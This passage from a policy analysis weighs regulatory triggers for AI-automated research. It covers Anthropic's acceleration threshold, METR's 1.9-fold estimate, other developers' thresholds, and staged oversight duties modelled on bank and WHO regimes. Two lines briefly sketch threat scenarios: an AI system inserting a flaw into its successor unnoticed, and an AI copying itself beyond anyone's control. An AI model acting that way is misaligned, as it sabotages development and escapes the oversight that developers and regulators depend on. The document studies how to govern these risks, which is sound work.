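Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety commitments. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before.

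For the second test, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest long period of progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can meet the test by observing the doubling or by expecting it.

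In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator, saw the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

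In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. This partly answers the criticism that spending on computers explains the change, although companies also use computing power for experiments.

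On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended IPO prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

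### Why the two measures can diverge

Anthropic's index measures who does the work, while the twofold test measures how fast the models improve. Suppose AI leads a fraction *a* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, and the rest continues at its old speed. The whole then goes

1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*)

times as fast. With *a* at 26 percent and an illustrative *k* of 10, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.3. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the factor would be 1.35, because people would still have to do the other 74 percent. On this simple model, AI would have to lead at least half the work for the pace to double.

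But Claude also helps with work it does not lead. If another 64 percent of the work went 1.5 times as fast, again an illustrative figure, the overall factor would be 1.8. The model simplifies research to a fixed list of tasks done one after another. In practice, experiments may have to wait for computing power, which would lower the factor, and one very good idea from an AI system could raise it.

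The index could therefore rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent while Anthropic still considered the twofold test unmet. A company could also double its pace by using AI for a few decisive tasks while its AI-led share stayed low.

### Thresholds at other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for automated research in their safety frameworks. The definitions below come from the 2025 versions, and either company may have changed its definitions since.

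| Developer | Threshold for assistance or acceleration | Threshold for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected | A model that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost |
| OpenAI | Help equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in one-fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |
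| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially" faster than historical rates | A model that could replace any of its AI research teams at comparable cost |

A 1.9-fold acceleration would be just below Anthropic's numerical threshold and far below OpenAI's fivefold one, but it might already count as "substantial" at Google DeepMind. A regulator that relied on each developer's own threshold would therefore treat the same acceleration differently at each company.

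OpenAI also publishes figures on how its researchers use coding agents and how often people have to intervene. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set a level at which its published metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development, watch for threats from both staff and AI systems, and publish further reports, but on 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met its threshold.

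### A screen followed by review

A version of FSOC's 2012 screen could require a minimum size and at least one sign of extensive automation. The thresholds below and the figures for Fenwick, the invented developer, are illustrative.

| Measure | Threshold | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Fenwick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on AI development (required) | $1 billion | Above | $0.4 billion |
| Research that AI leads | 25% | 26% | 45% |
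| Pace compared with earlier trend | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| AI-written code that nobody reviews | 20% | Not public | 35% |

Anthropic would go on to a full review and Fenwick would not, even though Fenwick has automated more of its research and supervises it less closely. Officials would need the power to review smaller companies, as FSOC did. They would also have to expect companies to adjust their figures to stay below the thresholds. Anthropic could get below the 25 percent threshold by having staff closely direct a little more of Claude's work, though it would still meet the threshold for pace.

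The review would have to establish separately what the automation could lead to, since METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by July but also agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Officials who designated Anthropic only because its share was 26 percent would repeat the mistake for which FSOC lost to MetLife. They would need to describe how automation at the company could cause harm, for example if an AI system inserted a flaw into its successor and overworked reviewers missed it.

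A review suits this problem because reviewers can consider evidence that no single metric captures, but it depends heavily on access. METR needed about 11 weeks, with internal data and staff interviews, to study a company that had invited it in. Studying a company that opposed designation would probably take longer.

### A score relative to other developers

The scoring method for global banks needs amounts that officials can add up. Anthropic's 26 percent is unsuitable because it is a share of one company's work, and research programmes differ in size. The computing power that each developer devotes to AI-led research would be a better basis. The amounts below are illustrative, and each score is the developer's share of the total multiplied by 10,000.

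| Developer | Computing power for AI-led research | Score | Score if everyone's use grows tenfold | Score if Brightwell stops reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 40 units | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,714 |
| Brightwell | 30 units | 3,000 | 3,000 | None |
| Calder | 20 units | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,857 |
| Fenwick | 10 units | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,429 |

If automation rose tenfold at every AI developer, their relative scores would not change, even though people who want a trigger worry most about such a rise. Relative scores for banks have the same weakness, but it matters more for AI because all the leading developers are automating at once.

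The scores are also unstable because there are so few developers. Removing one bank from a sample of 75 hardly changes the other banks' scores, but removing Brightwell raises every other developer's score by more than 40 percent. The same would happen if Brightwell paused its automated research for safety reasons, so its rivals might get heavier duties as a result.

The data for a real score do not exist yet. Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish comparable figures, but OpenAI's metrics differ from Anthropic's index. If Anthropic alone reported, it would score 10,000 whatever it did. A relative score might still help officials divide a limited number of inspectors among developers. To decide when duties begin, they would need a score based on fixed amounts, like the Federal Reserve's second score for US banks.

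### A sliding scale

A scale modelled on the countercyclical buffer could, as an illustration, start at an AI-led share of 10 percent and reach the maximum duty at 50 percent:

duty = (share − 10) / 40

Anthropic's share was less than 1 percent in February, which would create no duty. In August it was 26 percent, which would create 16/40, or 40 percent, of the maximum duty. If the maximum duty were for outside reviewers to check 5 percent of all AI-led work, they would check 2 percent at the August share.

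The scale avoids a sudden jump in duties, but every measurement error changes the duty. If a different rater put the August share at 21 percent, the duty would fall to 27.5 percent of the maximum, and at 31 percent it would rise to 52.5 percent. A scale based on acceleration would make the duty even less certain. If it ran from no acceleration to a threefold pace, METR's central estimate of 1.9 would give 45 percent of the maximum duty, but the estimate's confidence interval would span 25 to 90 percent.

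A long notice period would defeat the purpose. The share rose by at least 25 percentage points in six months, and at that rate it would reach 50 percent, the level at which the maximum is due, around February 2027. With the buffer's notice of up to 12 months, a duty announced in September 2026 might not begin until September 2027, half a year too late. Banks need that time to raise capital, but a developer could probably hire reviewers faster.

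The comparison with capital is also weak because extra capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, and banks can draw on it in a crisis. Checking 2 percent of the work may miss a flaw, and it leaves nothing to draw on later. A duty at 40 percent of the maximum would require 40 percent of the effort but might provide much more or much less than 40 percent of the protection.

### A committee and one decision-maker

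A regime based on the WHO's would replace the formula with a definition, such as "an extraordinary acceleration of AI research that endangers the public and may require a coordinated response". Suppose that on 12 November 2026 the US Commerce Secretary had asked nine experts whether Anthropic's research met that definition.

The experts would have had METR's estimate of 1.9 and Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own threshold, and they could easily have disagreed. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. An expert who agreed with her would call the acceleration extraordinary. Another might ask who was in danger, and point out that METR thought the July models posed little catastrophic risk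 and that few of the forecasts behind Anthropic's decision were public.

The Secretary could then decide either way, as the WHO's Director-General did when his committee split over mpox. Of the four designs, only this one could easily consider forecasts about unfinished models. Members could also read confidential evidence, but outsiders would then have to trust them.

Finding independent members would be difficult because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Even METR, which is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, depends on developers for access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These ties do not make METR's findings unreliable, but the WHO's experience with swine flu suggests disclosing them before anyone asks.

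A declaration would also need consequences. The Secretary could issue it quickly and easily if it were only a warning, but developers could then ignore it. If it restricted research, companies would demand hearings and court review, and the process would lose much of its speed.

### How fast each procedure moves

One way to compare the designs is by how much AI systems might change while officials follow each procedure. A common measure is task length, the time a skilled person would need for a task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that task length doubles roughly every four months, while IFP estimates about seven months for software engineering. After *m* months, task length has grown by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) on the first estimate and 2^(*m*/7) on the second.

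| Procedure | Months | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From bank data to a higher G-SIB surcharge | 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| FSOC's review of MetLife | 17 | 19-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Notice before a higher countercyclical buffer | 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| From the first notice of COVID-19 to the WHO's declaration | 1 | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |

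Suppose an AI system can complete a task that takes a person one eight-hour day. On the faster estimate, after a month its successors could handle a task that takes about nine and a half hours. After a review as long as FSOC's review of MetLife, they could handle one that takes about 19 working days.

The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, but a shortage of data or computing power could slow the trend, and progress could also speed up. Even if the assumption holds, a 19-fold increase in task length does not mean a 19-fold increase in danger or in the speed of research. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real research, and a system that can do longer tasks may also be better supervised.

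The periods also cover different steps. MetLife's 17 months included gathering the evidence, whereas the buffer's 12 months begin after officials have decided. The WHO needed only a month partly because its declaration imposed no requirements on anyone. A regime for AI could combine a slow permanent designation with temporary measures that start at once, so the length of the full procedure would matter less.

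### Where the analogies fail

Regulators tested the credit-to-GDP gap on 36 banking crises before they chose its thresholds. Nobody can test thresholds for automated research this way, because it has never caused a catastrophe. Any claim that a 25 percent threshold is safer than a 50 percent one therefore rests on reasoning alone, and officials cannot estimate how often either would miss a real danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk from AI. But respondents also doubted that anyone could define a useful threshold. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway progress.

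AI research has already accelerated, so officials could at least test whether an indicator detects acceleration. The early results are mixed. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. Estimates of the current acceleration also rose quickly. Thezvi notes that Anthropic put the acceleration factor at 1.5 or more in one model's documentation, and METR estimated 1.9 about six weeks later. Another model's documentation had given 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Infobae reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. The credit gap has a similar problem because it is measured against an estimated trend.

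The small number of developers causes problems besides unstable relative scores. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments publish some confidential figures only as industry totals. But with three or four large developers, a company could subtract its own figure from the total and learn much about its rivals. A designated company could also complain that its competitors escaped designation, as could each of the four companies FSOC designated.

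Self-reported data may be the most serious practical weakness. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions to METR's November assessment. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a fair argument against publishing the details, but not against showing them to a regulator in confidence.

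Surveys of staff are even less reliable. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey about model use provided little evidence on risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. The models were improving only about twice as fast as before. A trigger based on such polls would depend on employees' impressions, and a company could change the answers by rewording the question.

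The way Anthropic disclosed its November decision is more encouraging. The company reported it in its prospectus, where US securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A legal duty to disclose may have produced information that voluntary reporting had not yet provided, though Anthropic had also promised a fuller report of its own.

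The possibility of irreversible harm also changes the calculation. A country can rebuild its banks after a crisis, at great cost, but there might be no way to undo an AI system copying itself beyond anyone's control. If missing a real danger would do 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should act whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1 percent. Nobody can measure the risk from automated research that precisely, so almost any evidence or guess could then justify a restriction.

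False alarms can also do irreversible harm. IFP points out that more advanced AI could help find cures for diseases, and people who die during an unnecessary delay do not benefit when it ends. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to be cautious about both errors, although a missed alarm could do far more harm.

### Staged duties and early reporting

A common reply to these objections is that the first duties don't have to be restrictions. Asking for a quarterly report costs much less than stopping a research programme, so officials can justify it on weaker evidence. IFP recommends starting with measures that are cheap, or that would be useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It also wants to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

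A staged regime might look like this, with illustrative thresholds throughout:

| Stage | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion in yearly spending on AI development | Confidential quarterly figures on automation, pace and oversight |
| 2 | AI leads 10% of research, or pace reaches 1.25 times the earlier trend | Outside evaluators see the unredacted evidence |
| 3 | AI leads 25% of research, or pace reaches 1.5 times the earlier trend | Independent checks on selected research |
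| 4 | Officials find a specific risk of severe harm | Temporary limits on the riskiest research |

The first stage has no automation threshold, so a company cannot avoid it by declining to measure automation. It also protects companies that are open about their research. If duties applied only to developers that already published their figures, Anthropic would be the first to face them, and its rivals would have good reason not to publish theirs. After a few years, the reports would give officials the record they now lack for choosing the later thresholds, at least those for acceleration if not those for catastrophe.

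The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose could serve as the third-stage checks. Independent auditors would choose an important experiment or system change and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody could explain a key part, work on it would stop until somebody could. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release its work. The threshold would then be a level of human understanding, which officials could test without knowing how much acceleration is dangerous. But a team could fully understand its work and still make dangerous progress, and auditors with the necessary knowledge would be scarce.

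The fourth stage would not have to stop progress. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today, even if developers moved resources away from the most dangerous automated research. Bodkin and colleagues mention a stricter proposal by Lifland and colleagues, which would cap the computing power for capabilities research and require a delay before a company could use a new model for AI research.

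Critics can object that reporting alone protects nobody. Most governments wasted the month after the WHO's COVID-19 declaration, and officials with years of reports on automation might never move to the fourth stage. Staging also assumes that the stages come one at a time. Under these thresholds, Anthropic's AI-led share would have placed it in the first stage in February and the third by August, with only two quarterly reports in between. If its outside evaluators had needed as long as METR did, they might have finished the second-stage work after the third stage had begun.
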